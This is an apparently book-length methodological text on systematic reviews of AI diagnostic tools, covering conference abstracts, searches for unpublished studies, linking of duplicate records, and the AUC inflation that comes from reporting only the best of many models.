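AI studies can also change between the conference and the journal in ways that drug trials do not, because a team can retrain its model, add patients or choose a different threshold. The abstract and the paper may then describe two different tools, so a disagreement between their figures would not show which one is wrong.

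### A trial run with 90 abstracts

The most detailed test of what abstracts contribute to a single review comes from anaesthesia. A Cochrane review of 585 randomised trials had compared drugs for preventing nausea and vomiting after surgery. It used a network meta-analysis, which ranks many treatments by combining trials that compare different pairs of them. The review team had excluded trials known only from abstracts because it already expected to read more than 1,000 reports in full.

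In *Include or not to include conference abstracts in systematic reviews*, Hackenbroich and colleagues (2022) looked for conference abstracts in an earlier review's list of excluded studies and in the proceedings of three anaesthesia societies for meetings up to 2017. They had 90 left after removing duplicates and ineligible records, including abstracts that had since become full papers.

Only 13 of the 90 abstracts (14%) clearly met the review's criteria. Hackenbroich and colleagues couldn't tell whether the other 77 did. Of these, 71% had too little information on whether all patients received the same anaesthetic, 56% had too little detail about patients' ages, and nearly half described the outcomes too vaguely. By comparison, the original review team was unable to classify only 12% of the full-text reports it assessed.

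The abstracts were also hard to appraise. None was rated at low overall risk of bias, compared with 27% of the trials in the review, and 62% were rated at high risk, largely because of poor reporting. The median abstract covered 4 of the 17 items on the reporting checklist for trial abstracts. Abstracts published after that checklist appeared in 2008 were no better than earlier ones.

Six of the 13 eligible abstracts had usable data, covering seven outcomes with one to three studies each. Adding them made no important difference to the estimated effects or the ranking of the drugs. The largest change was for palonosetron, which prevents vomiting. Its risk ratio (the risk of vomiting with the drug divided by the risk without it) went from 0.62 to 0.63, and the upper limit of the confidence interval fell from 0.80 to 0.79. This moved the interval just past a boundary the review team had set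 in advance, so the interpretation changed from uncertain to an important benefit. The certainty of the evidence on headache as a side effect of palonosetron rose from very low to low.

Hackenbroich and colleagues concluded that the search took a lot of work and added little. The small effect on the estimates was almost inevitable, since the six abstracts increased the number of trials by about 1%. Only 6 of 90 abstracts contributed anything, and that finding is more likely to apply elsewhere. But it comes from one topic, and a single reviewer did the screening and extraction, consulting a second on difficult points.

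### Whether the result carries over to AI diagnosis

Reviews of AI tools are much smaller. The CT review of masses near the ovary had 11 studies, and the heart transplant review had 16 diagnostic accuracy studies. Six usable abstracts added to 11 full reports would make up about a third of the evidence. If the abstracts reported weaker results, the pooled estimate could change noticeably.

The anaesthesia review also had unusually narrow criteria. Hackenbroich and colleagues suggest that reviews with broader criteria could accept more abstracts despite missing information. A reviewer of AI tools typically needs to know which disease the tool detects, what kind of scan or test it reads and what the reference standard was, and an author can state this in two sentences.

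Publication bias seems to have been slight in the anaesthesia trials. The review team suspected it in only 7 of the 64 comparisons that had enough trials to check. Adding missing studies changes little where bias is slight, but nobody knows whether it is slight in AI diagnostics.

In other respects, abstracts are probably less useful for AI than for drugs. A reviewer can pool a drug trial using the number of patients and events in each group, but pooling an AI study requires a two-by-two table at a stated threshold and knowing that the test patients were not used to train the model. A trial register may supply what a drug trial's abstract leaves out, but most retrospective AI studies are not registered.

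The best evidence on how well AI abstracts meet these needs comes from Dratsch, Caldeira and colleagues (2020). *Artificial intelligence abstracts from the European Congress of Radiology* checked all 184 abstracts submitted under the AI topic at the 2019 congress against STARD for Abstracts, a list of what authors should report when they summarise a diagnostic accuracy study. The paper used 10 of the 11 items, leaving out the registration number, which the congress didn't usually ask for.

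The average abstract covered 5.4 of the 10 items. Nearly every abstract stated its objectives and interpreted its results, which raised the average. Without those two items, it is 3.4 out of 8. Dratsch and colleagues also gave 96% of abstracts credit for reporting estimates of accuracy, although the checklist item also calls for a measure of precision. Only 24% reported confidence intervals, so a strict reading would lower the ten-item average to about 4.6.

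The individual items matter more to a reviewer than the total:

| What the abstract reported | Share of 184 abstracts |
|---|---|
| Some estimate of accuracy | 96% |
| Number of participants | 65% |
| The AI tool and the reference standard | 62% |
| Testing on data not used in training | 42% |
| Numbers with and without the disease | 40% |
| Whether data collection was prospective or retrospective | 34% |
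| Confidence intervals | 24% |
| How patients were selected (consecutive, random or convenience) | 14% |
| Eligibility criteria and setting | 9% |

A reviewer can't rebuild the two-by-two table without knowing how many patients had the disease and how many didn't, so at most 40% of these abstracts could have entered a standard meta-analysis. The share that also reported testing on unseen data is probably lower. A reviewer can learn very little from an AUC of 0.95 if the abstract doesn't say where the test patients came from, because the figure could come from the training data.

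Only 111 of the 184 abstracts set out to measure accuracy. About 17% of the 184 dealt with segmentation, in which software outlines an organ or tumour, and 11% with technical tasks such as image reconstruction. Seventy-four abstracts gave numbers with and without the disease, so at most two-thirds of the 111 could have supplied a table, and fewer if some of the 74 were not accuracy studies.

One radiologist did all the coding and counted only what an abstract stated explicitly. The congress introduced the STARD checklist for its 2020 meeting, so later abstracts may be more complete. But the anaesthesia abstracts didn't improve after a new checklist came out, although those conferences hadn't required authors to follow it.

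Abstracts chosen for oral presentation were reported no better than those shown as posters, covering an average of 5.35 items compared with 5.39. Accepting talks and rejecting posters would therefore not give a reviewer better-reported abstracts. Dratsch and colleagues also found that the congress had accepted one abstract twice with minimal changes, so it is worth checking for duplicates even within a single meeting.

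### What Cochrane and AHRQ advise

Scherer and Saldanha described the official advice as conflicting. They wrote that Cochrane recommended always searching for abstracts and including them, while AHRQ recommended only that reviewers consider a search. They cited Cochrane's 2011 handbook, and its current wording gives reviewers more discretion.

Cochrane now treats searching and eligibility separately. Its *Searching for studies*, a list of standards for reviews of treatments, rates searching conference abstracts and other grey literature as "highly desirable", one step below mandatory. It requires reviewers to search relevant trial registers and to justify any restriction on publication format.

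Cochrane requires reviewers to include studies regardless of publication status unless they explicitly justify excluding them. McKenzie and colleagues say that excluding them would need a "compelling argument". They concede that the unpublished studies reviewers find may not represent all unpublished studies, but argue that excluding every unpublished study would introduce a worse bias.

AHRQ's guide deals mainly with searching. Balshem and colleagues advise reviewers to "routinely consider" searching abstracts and to ask the review's expert panel which meetings matter. They also advise against using abstracts to judge whether a study's authors reported their outcomes selectively. A result that appears in the abstract but not in the paper may have been suppressed or may have changed once the data were complete.

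In practice, a reviewer who omits abstracts has to justify that choice under Cochrane's rules, while under AHRQ's the reviewer has to show that they considered searching for them. Neither body tells reviewers to pool every abstract they find.

Both sets of advice concern treatments. Balshem and colleagues say that nobody had evaluated how useful these sources are for dealing with reporting bias in observational studies, which make up most AI diagnostic research. A reviewer of AI tools can use the reasoning but can't claim that evidence from diagnostic studies supports it.

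### A rule based on the evidence already found

Scherer and Saldanha suggest that reviewers look at the full reports first. If these show, with reasonable precision, either a sizeable effect or clearly no effect, a search for abstracts may be unnecessary. If the full reports are few, small, imprecise or inconsistent, abstracts are probably worth the effort. Reviewers who include them should try to contact the researchers, check registers and protocols for missing details, and always repeat the meta-analysis without the abstracts. Most guidance calls this repeat a sensitivity analysis, but the term "with-and-without analysis" avoids confusion with a test's sensitivity.

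Reviewers who follow this rule put effort where it can change a decision. But Scherer and Saldanha deliberately don't define "sizeable" or "reasonable precision", and diagnostic tests have no natural equivalent of a drug that does nothing. A reviewer can instead take the lowest accuracy at which the tool would be worth using and ask how many abstracts with weak results it would take to lower the pooled accuracy to that level.

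Suppose a hospital would accept a tool only if its sensitivity were at least 85%. Full reports covering 1,000 patients with the disease give 92%. If the missing abstracts averaged 80%, they would need to cover 1,400 patients with the disease to lower the combined sensitivity to 85%. Among AI abstracts at the European congress that gave a number of participants, the median was 104. If half had the disease, it would take 27 abstracts to reach 1,400. If the full reports instead covered only 300 patients with the disease and gave 87%, abstracts covering 120 such patients would be enough, so two or three abstracts could change the decision.

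This calculation weights every patient equally. Many meta-analyses give small studies more weight than that, so fewer abstracts might be enough. But some of the 104 participants will have been used for training, leaving fewer for testing.

The rule has a serious weakness where publication bias is strong. In the earlier example, twenty small studies had all beaten the true sensitivity of 80%, and the pooled interval ran from 82% to 87%. That interval looks reasonably precise, and a hospital that needed only 75% would see no reason to search further. But the precision comes from the number or size of the published studies and does not account for the missing ones. The rule is therefore safest to use when the pooled figure is far from the level that matters.

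Reviewers normally set eligibility criteria before they see any results, and McKenzie and colleagues warn against changing a protocol because of the findings. A reviewer who applies the rule informally could look for abstracts only when the published results are unwelcome. Reviewers can prevent this by writing the conditions for including abstracts into the protocol, for example: "We will include abstracts if the full reports cover fewer than 500 patients with the disease, or if the confidence interval for sensitivity includes 85%."

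### Exclude, list or pool

Leaving abstracts out makes most sense when there are many large full reports and the pooled accuracy is far from the level that would change a decision. It can also be reasonable for a rapid review with a fixed deadline. The reviewer should give the reason in the protocol, still include full conference papers, and acknowledge that the review can't identify findings that were presented at conferences but never published in journals.

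Listing abstracts without pooling them suits most reviews of AI tools, because the typical abstract shows that a study exists but reports too little to pool. The reviewer searches for abstracts, matches them to full papers and puts the unmatched ones in a table with the meeting, year, tool, number of patients and any reported accuracy. Cochrane reviewers have a category for records they can't yet judge, "studies awaiting classification". Readers can see from the table whether 3 studies or 30 lack a matching full paper, and whether the reported figures are broadly in line with the pooled one. This takes nearly as much searching as full inclusion, but much less data extraction and correspondence.

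Pooling abstracts with full reports is worth considering when the full reports are few, small or contradictory and at least some abstracts have the necessary data. A sensible minimum is a two-by-two table, a named reference standard and a clear statement that the training data included no test patients. Authors can sometimes supply missing data. The reviewer should report the pooled accuracy with and without the abstracts, and say in advance which is the main result.

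In *Impact of including conference abstracts in systematic reviews*, Oliveros, Ibrahim and colleagues plan to measure how including abstracts changes the estimated effects and the certainty of the evidence in a continually updated review of COVID-19 drugs. Both matter because a pooled estimate can stay the same while reviewers' confidence in it falls. Their plan is itself a conference abstract with no results yet, so another reviewer could list it but would have nothing to pool.

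A review can also pool the abstracts that meet the minimum and list the others. That uses the most information, but it gives reviewers more room for judgement. A reviewer who has seen that an abstract reports a sensitivity of 60% may find its description of the reference standard less convincing than that of an abstract reporting 95%. Two reviewers can guard against this by independently applying the minimum to copies with the accuracy figures blanked out.

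## Searching for unpublished studies and testing whether they change the result

No single source covers all unpublished studies, so reviewers who decide to list or pool them have to search several. It makes sense for reviewers to start with the large databases, which return the most records for the least work, and to write to authors last, when they know what is missing.

### Databases, proceedings and registers

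MEDLINE, the database behind most PubMed searches, largely leaves out meeting abstracts. Embase labels the ones it indexes by type, so a reviewer can separate them from journal articles or accidentally exclude them all with one filter. The Conference Proceedings Citation Index and BIOSIS Previews hold others. But Korevaar, Salameh and colleagues (2020), who examined 200 reviews of diagnostic accuracy in *Searching practices and inclusion of unpublished studies in systematic reviews*, point out that many conferences appear in none of these databases.

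*Systematic literature review and meta‐analysis of concordance and accuracy*, which covers routine blood tests before transfusion and not AI, took a common shortcut. It searched meetings by hand only for 2021 and 2022, on the assumption that Embase already held anything older. This would have missed older abstracts from any meeting that Embase doesn't index.

It is safer to name the two or three meetings where developers of the tool are likely to present, check whether the databases cover them, and search by hand any they don't cover. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) did this for two pathology congresses held in 2019, searching the PDF files for AI terms and looking through the titles for anything the terms had missed. Of 3,488 abstracts, 128 contained an AI term, few enough to read in a few hours,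 and 51 were AI accuracy studies.

The wording of the search matters as much as the choice of database. Many reviewers pick out diagnostic studies with a filter, a ready-made block of search terms such as "sensitivity" and "accuracy". Dracup warns that such filters are likely to miss relevant studies. Embase's own subject headings miss relevant studies too. In one evaluation, three key headings each retrieved fewer than half of the relevant studies, and together they retrieved 73%.

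Filters may do even worse with AI studies. The 51 pathology abstracts used 30 different measures of performance, and only 10 gave a sensitivity and 11 a specificity. A search that required those two words could have missed about four in five of the abstracts. Combining terms for the disease with terms for AI, without terms for accuracy, returns more irrelevant records but misses fewer studies. Dracup also suggests testing the draft search on a set of known relevant studies. For AI tools, that set should include at least one abstract and one full conference paper.

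Among the computing sources, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library hold full conference papers, as do the proceedings of MICCAI, the main conference on computer analysis of medical images. The papers usually describe the model in detail but the patients only briefly. Many test software that outlines organs or tumours, so a reviewer of diagnostic tools will discard most of what the search returns. The two libraries also don't accept the long queries that medical databases allow, so the reviewer needs a shorter version.

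Computer scientists tend to post preprints on arXiv, and clinical researchers use medRxiv. A preprint usually has as much detail as a journal article, so its results are far easier to pool than an abstract's. Authors can replace a preprint with a new version at any time, so the reviewer should record which version the figures came from. Searching these servers will not find studies that a team never wrote up.

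Trial registers are better at revealing studies still under way than finished ones with results. The Cochrane reviews that Korevaar and colleagues examined listed 80 ongoing studies, 56 of them found through registers, but only 1 of the 103 unpublished studies included across all 200 reviews was found that way. Few diagnostic accuracy studies are registered. Korevaar and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of those in leading journals were registered, and none of the 51 pathology abstracts gave a registration number.

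Reviewers rarely search regulators' records. Only 4 of the 200 reviews reported screening websites such as that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised and summaries of many of the applications. Some summaries report accuracy in a test that never appeared in a journal, but the summaries are often too brief to show how the company chose the patients. They also cover only successful applications, so a reviewer who relies on them may add more good results than bad ones.

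Finally, the reviewer should check the reference lists of every included study. Dracup cites an analysis of nine reviews by one research group in which searching MEDLINE and Embase would have found 85% of the included studies, and checking reference lists raised that to 93%.

### How often reviewers find unpublished studies

Korevaar and colleagues compared 100 non-Cochrane reviews published between October 2017 and January 2018 with the first 100 Cochrane reviews of diagnostic accuracy, which appeared between 2009 and 2018. They counted a study as unpublished if it had no full report in a peer-reviewed journal.

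| | Non-Cochrane reviews | Cochrane reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Searched a source of unpublished studies | 22 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Searched a source of conference abstracts | 6 | 45 |
| Searched a trial register | 12 | 39 |
| Explicitly barred some or all unpublished studies | 36 | 10 |
| Barred conference abstracts in particular | 23 | 8 |
| Included at least one unpublished study | 17 | 23 |
| Unpublished share of all included studies | 39 of 2,082 (1.9%) | 64 of 2,780 (2.3%) |

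Nearly all the unpublished studies (97 of 103) were conference abstracts. If 29% of completed studies never reach a journal, as in the RSNA cohort, there would be about 830 unpublished studies alongside the 2,043 published ones in the non-Cochrane reviews. The reviewers included 39 unpublished studies, about 5% of that estimate.

Reviews omit some unpublished studies because reviewers exclude abstracts. But the share of unpublished studies was hardly higher in Cochrane reviews, even though few Cochrane reviewers excluded abstracts and two-thirds searched for unpublished work. Korevaar and colleagues suggest that many abstracts contain too little information to appraise or pool, and that literature searches may not find them. Korevaar and colleagues may also have missed some unpublished studies, because many reviewers didn't state which of their included studies were unpublished.

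About half of the reviews didn't state whether unpublished studies were eligible, and one that excluded "unpublished studies" still included a conference abstract. None reported where its abstracts came from, so the audit can't show which source is most worth searching. Reviewers could fix this with little effort by noting where they found each record they keep.

These reviews covered diagnostic tests in general, and the latest appeared in 2018. Reviewers of AI tools may search differently, but there seems to be no comparable audit of their work.

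### Linking the records of one study

To avoid counting patients twice, the reviewer has to work out which records describe the same study. A shared registration number is the most reliable sign. Without one, the reviewer can compare the name of the tool, the hospital, the dates of data collection, the number of patients and the full list of authors.

*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Tricuspid Regurgitation* (Eini, Serpoush and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight studies of AI that detects leaks in the heart's tricuspid valve. Some of the tools read echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) and others read electrocardiograms (recordings of its electrical activity). These studies show how easy or hard the matching can be.

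One medRxiv preprint, from Kwan, Berman and colleagues, is easy to match to its journal version. It describes 47,312 echocardiograms for building the software, 2,462 for testing it at the same hospital and 5,549 for testing it at Stanford. The journal version, *Automated Deep Learning Phenotyping of Tricuspid Regurgitation in Echocardiography* (Vrudhula, Vukadinovic and colleagues, 2025), has the same authors, and Eini and colleagues list it with the same three numbers. They correctly counted the study once.

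A conference abstract can be hard to match to its full article. *DELINEATE-Regurgitation* (Long, Jing and colleagues, 2024) is an abstract about an AI system of the same name, based on 93,065 echocardiograms from one centre. The full article, *Deep learning for echocardiographic assessment and risk stratification* (Long, Finer and colleagues), uses 71,660 from two sites. A reviewer who compared only the sizes would take these for separate studies. But the system has the same name in both, and all 13 people credited on the abstract are also credited on the article.

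Eini and colleagues counted the abstract and the article as two of their eight studies. In their discussion, they attribute 1,203,980 videos from 93,065 echocardiograms to the system, taking the first figure from the article and the second from the abstract. If every study had equal weight, counting the project twice would raise its share of the pooled result from 14% to 25%.

The accuracy figures also depend on which record a reviewer uses. The abstract reports a weighted kappa of 0.847 for agreement with cardiologists on the severity of tricuspid regurgitation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The article reports 0.73 at the hospital where the team built the system and 0.64 at the other. The test sets differ, and the team may have calculated kappa differently, so the lower figures don't prove that the first was wrong. A reviewer should still take the accuracy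 from the full article and keep the abstract on file as an earlier report of the same study.

Two other records mention the same system. *Cardiac imaging highlights from European Society of Cardiology 2024*, a round-up of the congress, repeats the abstract's numbers and adds no patients. The register entry for Columbia University's *DELINEATE-Prospective* describes an observational study that was about to start enrolling. Because it tests new patients, it is a separate study despite its nearly identical name, and it belongs in the review's list of ongoing studies.

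Studies with identical numbers aren't always duplicates. In Eini and colleagues' table of study characteristics, a Taiwanese ECG study has the same ages and rates of illness, to the decimal place, as the Californian study by Vrudhula and colleagues. Hospitals on different continents can't plausibly have patients who match this exactly, so this is almost certainly a copying error. The reviewer can settle such cases by checking the original papers.

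AI studies can also overlap, because unrelated teams often use the same public data. Cinq-Mars, Neylon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-enabled electrocardiogram assessment of valvular heart disease*, trained and tested their software on MIMIC-IV, an open collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Liang, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases*, used outpatients from the same hospital for their external test. Cinq-Mars and colleagues studied inpatients, but the same person can be an inpatient and an outpatient at different times, so the eight tricuspid studies may include some Boston patients twice. Neither paper gives enough detail to check.

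*Machine learning of electrophysiological signals for the prediction of ventricular arrhythmias* shows how much studies can reuse the same patients' data. It covers tools that predict dangerous heart rhythms, which is prognosis rather than diagnosis. The 24 studies with enough data to pool had only 344 different patients between them, or about 14 per study. The reviewers pooled only the best-performing model for each dataset or combination of datasets, which left seven models. This limits double counting but favours high results. A rule that doesn't depend on the results, such as taking the study with the largest test set, would avoid that bias.

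### What to ask authors and manufacturers

After linking the records, the reviewer can see what each study lacks. Full papers can have gaps too. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* included 100 studies, but only 48 had data usable in the meta-analysis.

Sometimes a reviewer can rebuild a two-by-two table from published figures alone. Cinq-Mars and colleagues report that 450 of the 5,538 patients in their test set had tricuspid regurgitation, and Eini and colleagues give the software's sensitivity as 69.6% and its specificity as 83.4%. The software therefore flagged about 313 of the 450 and cleared about 4,243 of the other 5,088. The abstract's figure of 27,689 includes the patients used for training, so using it would make the test set look five times as large as it was.

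When the numbers aren't there, a short email with an empty table to fill in is easier to answer than a general request for data. It should ask:

- What are the four counts of the two-by-two table, and at which threshold?
- Do the counts refer to patients, or to scans or slides? (Some pathology abstracts gave only the number of slides or biopsies.)
- Were any test patients also in the training data?
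- How many patients did the software fail to give a result for?
- How many models and thresholds did the team try, and how did it choose the one it reported?
- Has the team reported the same patients anywhere else, and does it know of other studies that never reached a journal?

Missing results can matter a great deal. Eini and colleagues note that in one of their eight studies, commercial software produced a prediction for only 38% of the 1,541 echocardiograms. A sensitivity calculated from that 38% doesn't describe how the software would perform if a hospital ran it on every patient. Knowing how many models were tried won't correct an accuracy figure, but it helps a reader judge how much of that figure may be due to picking the best model.

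Writing to authors is often worthwhile. Korevaar and colleagues found that 76 of the 200 reviews reported contacting at least one author, and 60 reported getting at least some of the data they wanted. These figures count reviews, so they don't show how often individual authors reply, and reviewers who got nothing may have been less likely to mention that they had tried. Authors with good results may also reply sooner. The review should therefore report how many authors didn't answer and any accuracy figures in those authors' abstracts.

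Manufacturers may know of evaluations that hospitals ran and never published, but only nine of the Cochrane reviews and none of the others reported contacting manufacturers. A company has an obvious reason to send its best studies. Reviewers can limit this by asking for a list of every accuracy evaluation the company has run or supported before asking for results. Dracup also recommends searching databases for the product's brand name, which can turn up independent tests that the company doesn't mention.

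### Tricuspid regurgitation with and without the abstracts

Eini and colleagues repeated their meta-analysis without the two conference abstracts, one by Long, Jing and colleagues and one by Cinq-Mars and colleagues. They compared the result with what they call the primary analysis, but the figures they give for that analysis differ from their headline result for the same eight studies.

| | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
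|---|---|---|
| All eight studies, as stated in the comparison | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| All eight studies, headline result | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.88) | 0.84 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Six full articles | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.89) | 0.82 (0.66 to 0.92) |

In Eini and colleagues' comparison, leaving out the abstracts lowers sensitivity by 0.01 and raises specificity by 0.01. Compared with their headline result, leaving them out raises sensitivity by 0.01 and lowers specificity by 0.02. They don't explain the discrepancy, so a reader can't tell in which direction the abstracts moved the result. Both changes are small, and they reasonably describe the pooled accuracy as stable, though that is a much weaker claim than saying that abstracts make no difference.

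One reason is that two studies out of eight have little effect on a pooled figure. If all the studies have about the same weight, the pooled figure changes by only a quarter of the gap between the abstracts and the articles. A drop in pooled sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.83 could, after rounding, reflect a gap of anything from 0 to 8 percentage points.

The gap is also very uncertain. Judging by the headline confidence interval, the sensitivities of the eight studies have a standard deviation of roughly 9 points, so the difference between the average of two studies and the average of the other six has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. A reviewer would need more than 80 abstracts and more than 80 full articles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap.

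The two abstracts may also have had opposite effects on the pooled sensitivity. One tested software that reads echocardiograms, for which the pooled sensitivity was 0.87, and the other tested software that reads ECGs, for which it was 0.72. Leaving out one study of each kind keeps the average nearly the same. Leaving out one study at a time gave pooled specificities from 0.80 to 0.86, so a single study can change the result more than both abstracts together.

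The comparison is even weaker because the DELINEATE abstract describes a project already included in the six full articles, so only the abstract by Cinq-Mars and colleagues adds a new project. This duplication also makes the six-article figure the better estimate, whatever one thinks of abstracts in general.

Above all, the comparison covers only abstracts that Eini and colleagues found and could use. They searched five databases but no preprint servers, trial registers or computing libraries. A study that was missing from all five databases, or was never reported even in an abstract, can't affect either figure.

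Larger comparisons are rare. Of the 200 reviews that Korevaar and colleagues examined, 12 planned to compare published with unpublished studies or to repeat the analysis without the unpublished ones. Only three did so, and none of them found a difference. Most of the other nine had too few unpublished studies. One of the three, a review by Wan and colleagues of two imaging tests for unexplained pancreatitis, had 12 abstracts among its 34 studies. If its results varied as much as the tricuspid results, even that comparison would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

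No larger review of AI tools appears to have published the same comparison of abstracts and articles. Until one does, a reviewer with only a few abstracts should report the difference between them and the articles with its confidence interval, because two similar pooled figures look more reassuring than they are. The review should also state how many abstracts lacked usable data, since the comparison leaves them out.

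## Recognising when a study reports only its best model

Authors who tried many models may report only the best one, and the reviewer has to detect this from the paper itself. It helps to know which choices the authors could have made after seeing their results, and how much those choices can raise the reported accuracy.

### What authors can choose after seeing the results

Building a diagnostic tool takes dozens of decisions. A team biases its results if it makes these decisions by trying several options on the test patients and keeping the best, but not if it makes them before seeing any test results.

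| Choice | How it can flatter the tool |
|---|---|
| Model type | Fit several kinds of model and feature the one with the highest AUC |
| Features | Try many subsets of the available measurements, possibly hundreds |
| Threshold | Put the cut-off where sensitivity and specificity look best on the test patients |
| Data split | Repeat the random division into training and test sets until the test set is an easy one |
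| Subgroup | Feature the patients in whom the tool worked best |
| Outcome definition | Replace the original diagnosis with a related outcome that is easier to predict |
| Measure | Lead with whichever of AUC, accuracy or sensitivity is highest |
| Comparator | Set a carefully tuned model against a basic version of its rival |

*Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, a 2023 paper by White and colleagues, lists several of these choices, along with adding patients until the AUC is high enough and rounding 0.79 up to 0.8. White and colleagues note that some researchers do these things believing they are following standard practice.

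The options multiply quickly. Three model types, four sets of features and five random splits give 60 results from a single set of patients.

### How far the best of ten models overstates accuracy

Suppose a team builds ten models, each with a true AUC of 0.80. It tests them on about 60 patients with the disease and 60 without, which gives each measured AUC a standard error of about 0.04. The team then features the model with the highest measured AUC, which is the one that sampling error favoured most.

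If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the largest of the ten errors is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above zero. The best observed AUC is therefore 0.80 + 1.54 × 0.04 on average, or about 0.86, although each model's true AUC is 0.80.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, approximate the multiplier for any number of models, K, by the value below which a fraction (K − α)/(K − 2α + 1) of the standard normal distribution lies, where α is a constant between 0.39 and 0.5. For ten models this gives between 1.56 and 1.64, slightly more than the exact figure.

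In practice the errors are correlated, because the team tests all ten models on the same patients, and a blurred scan will be hard for most of them to classify. Suppose the correlation is 0.8. Then 80% of the variance in each model's error is shared by all ten. The shared part of the error raises or lowers every AUC together, so on average it adds nothing to the best one. The remaining 20% varies between models, with a standard deviation of 0.04 × √0.2, or 0.018. The best AUC now averages 0.80 + 1.54 × 0.018, or about 0.83.

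| Equally good models tried | Average excess of the best AUC, independent errors | Average excess, errors correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.028 |
| 30 | 0.082 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.045 |

The excess in the best model's reported performance rises steeply over the first few models compared and slowly after that. It is also proportional to the standard error, so quadrupling the size of the test set halves it.

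In the salivary gland study by Shen and colleagues, the 30 tabulated models had a median AUC of 0.68 on 39 test patients, and the best had 0.817. If about half of those patients had a complete capsule, the standard error would be about 0.09. The best of 30 models with a true AUC of 0.68 would then average 0.86 if their errors were independent and 0.76 if the errors correlated at 0.8. The reported 0.817 lies between these values, so luck could account for its entire lead over the median model.

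McLatchie and Vehtari point out that the inflation is smaller when one model really is better than the rest. If one of the ten had a true AUC of 0.90, the others had 0.80 and the errors correlated at 0.8, the better model would almost always score highest, and its measured AUC would be about right on average.

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the effect on real data. They took gene activity measurements from 62 colon samples and 102 prostate samples, some cancerous and some normal, and shuffled the labels at random so that no method could truly do better than guessing. They ran 124 variants of ten standard methods on 20 such shuffles, using cross-validation, which trains a model on most of the samples and tests it on the rest, repeating until every sample has been tested.

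The median error rate across all 124 variants was 43% for colon and 52% for prostate, but the best variant typically had an error rate of only 31% for colon and 41% for prostate. Calling every colon sample cancerous would have been wrong 35% of the time, so the best variant seemed to have learned something from meaningless labels. Most of the bias came from choosing among the ten methods, and tuning their settings added only moderately to it.

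Boulesteix and Strobl also tested smaller subsets of the data with the true labels. Even with 60% of the samples, the best error rate stayed at about 12% to 13% for colon and 5% to 6% for prostate. Each method does worse with fewer samples, but the results also vary more, and the luckiest variant gains about as much from that variation as the typical one loses. A small study that matches a large one may therefore owe its result to reporting only the luckiest variant.

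### Why fresh patients remove the excess

Suppose the team now tests only its winning model on 120 new patients. The model won partly because the original test patients happened to suit it, but the new patients played no part in choosing it. Across many such tests, its AUC would average 0.80. A single result could easily be 0.76 or 0.84, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

The excess returns if the team runs all ten models on the new patients and again highlights the best, or gradually if the team keeps adjusting its model after each look at the results. Boulesteix and Strobl therefore advise researchers not to open the validation data until they have settled on a final model, though they thought this practical only for studies with about 150 samples or more.

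Smaller studies can use nested cross-validation, in which an inner round chooses the settings and an outer round measures accuracy on samples the inner round didn't use. Varma and Simon (2006) tested this on simulated data in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. Boulesteix and Strobl accepted that it deals with the bias from tuning, but were not ready to recommend it for choosing between methods, partly because of the computing time, which is a weaker objection now than in 2009.

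Reporting all ten results lets the reader see the excess, though it doesn't remove it. In the example, the ten AUCs would typically run from about 0.74 to 0.86 with independent errors, or from 0.77 to 0.83 with correlated ones. The reader would recognise 0.86 as the highest of ten results centred on 0.80.

Even a full list of results doesn't show which figure to believe. Boulesteix and Strobl object to averaging them, because a team could move the average by adding good or bad models. They suggest comparing the best result with the best that the same search finds on shuffled labels, which accounts for the number of variants tried. For the colon data, the lowest error rate was 11% with the real labels and 31% with shuffled ones.

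A team can also test many models on its final patients and widen the margins of error to account for the number tested. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) gives an example with 25 risk models, tested on 71 people with the disease and 119 without. After this correction, a model had to show a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 70%. Four models passed, so the team could choose the simplest.

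### How many models researchers build

Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, sampled a tenth of the articles from their PubMed search for 2018 and 2019. They identified 152 studies of machine-learning prediction models, 58 diagnostic and 94 prognostic. Together, the studies developed 1,429 models and validated 219.

That is an average of 9.4 models per study, close to the ten in the worked example. A few studies may have built dozens of models while many built one or two. The average is probably also too low, since a reviewer can count only the models that authors mention. Building many models is not a fault in itself, and the total of 1,429 indicates how much room there was for selection, not how often authors left results out.

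Andaur Navarro and colleagues excluded software that helps to read images, so we can infer little about radiology from the figure. They judged that 85 of the 152 studies had too few patients with the outcome and that only half had dealt properly with overfitting. Having fewer such patients increases the standard error of each model's measured performance, which increases the apparent gain from picking the best of nine or ten models. They rated 56 of the 58 diagnostic models at high risk of bias. Their checklist does not directly cover how many models a team tried, so even a low-risk rating would not show whether a study had reported only its best one.

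### Too many AUCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9

Researchers often describe an AUC above 0.7 as acceptable, above 0.8 as excellent and above 0.9 as outstanding. These cut-offs have no scientific basis, but they give authors targets. White and colleagues reasoned that if authors aim for them, published AUCs should cluster just above each one.

"Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models" used a text-extraction program to search more than 19 million PubMed abstracts, and collected 306,888 AUC values from the 96,986 abstracts that gave any. Nearly a third of the values were confidence limits. The study grouped the other values, about 214,000, into steps of 0.01 and compared the counts with a smooth curve. There was a large excess just above 0.7, a shortage just below 0.8, and further excesses just above 0.8 and 0.9, amounting to thousands of unexpected values. The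 pattern remained when the study used only the highest AUC in each abstract.

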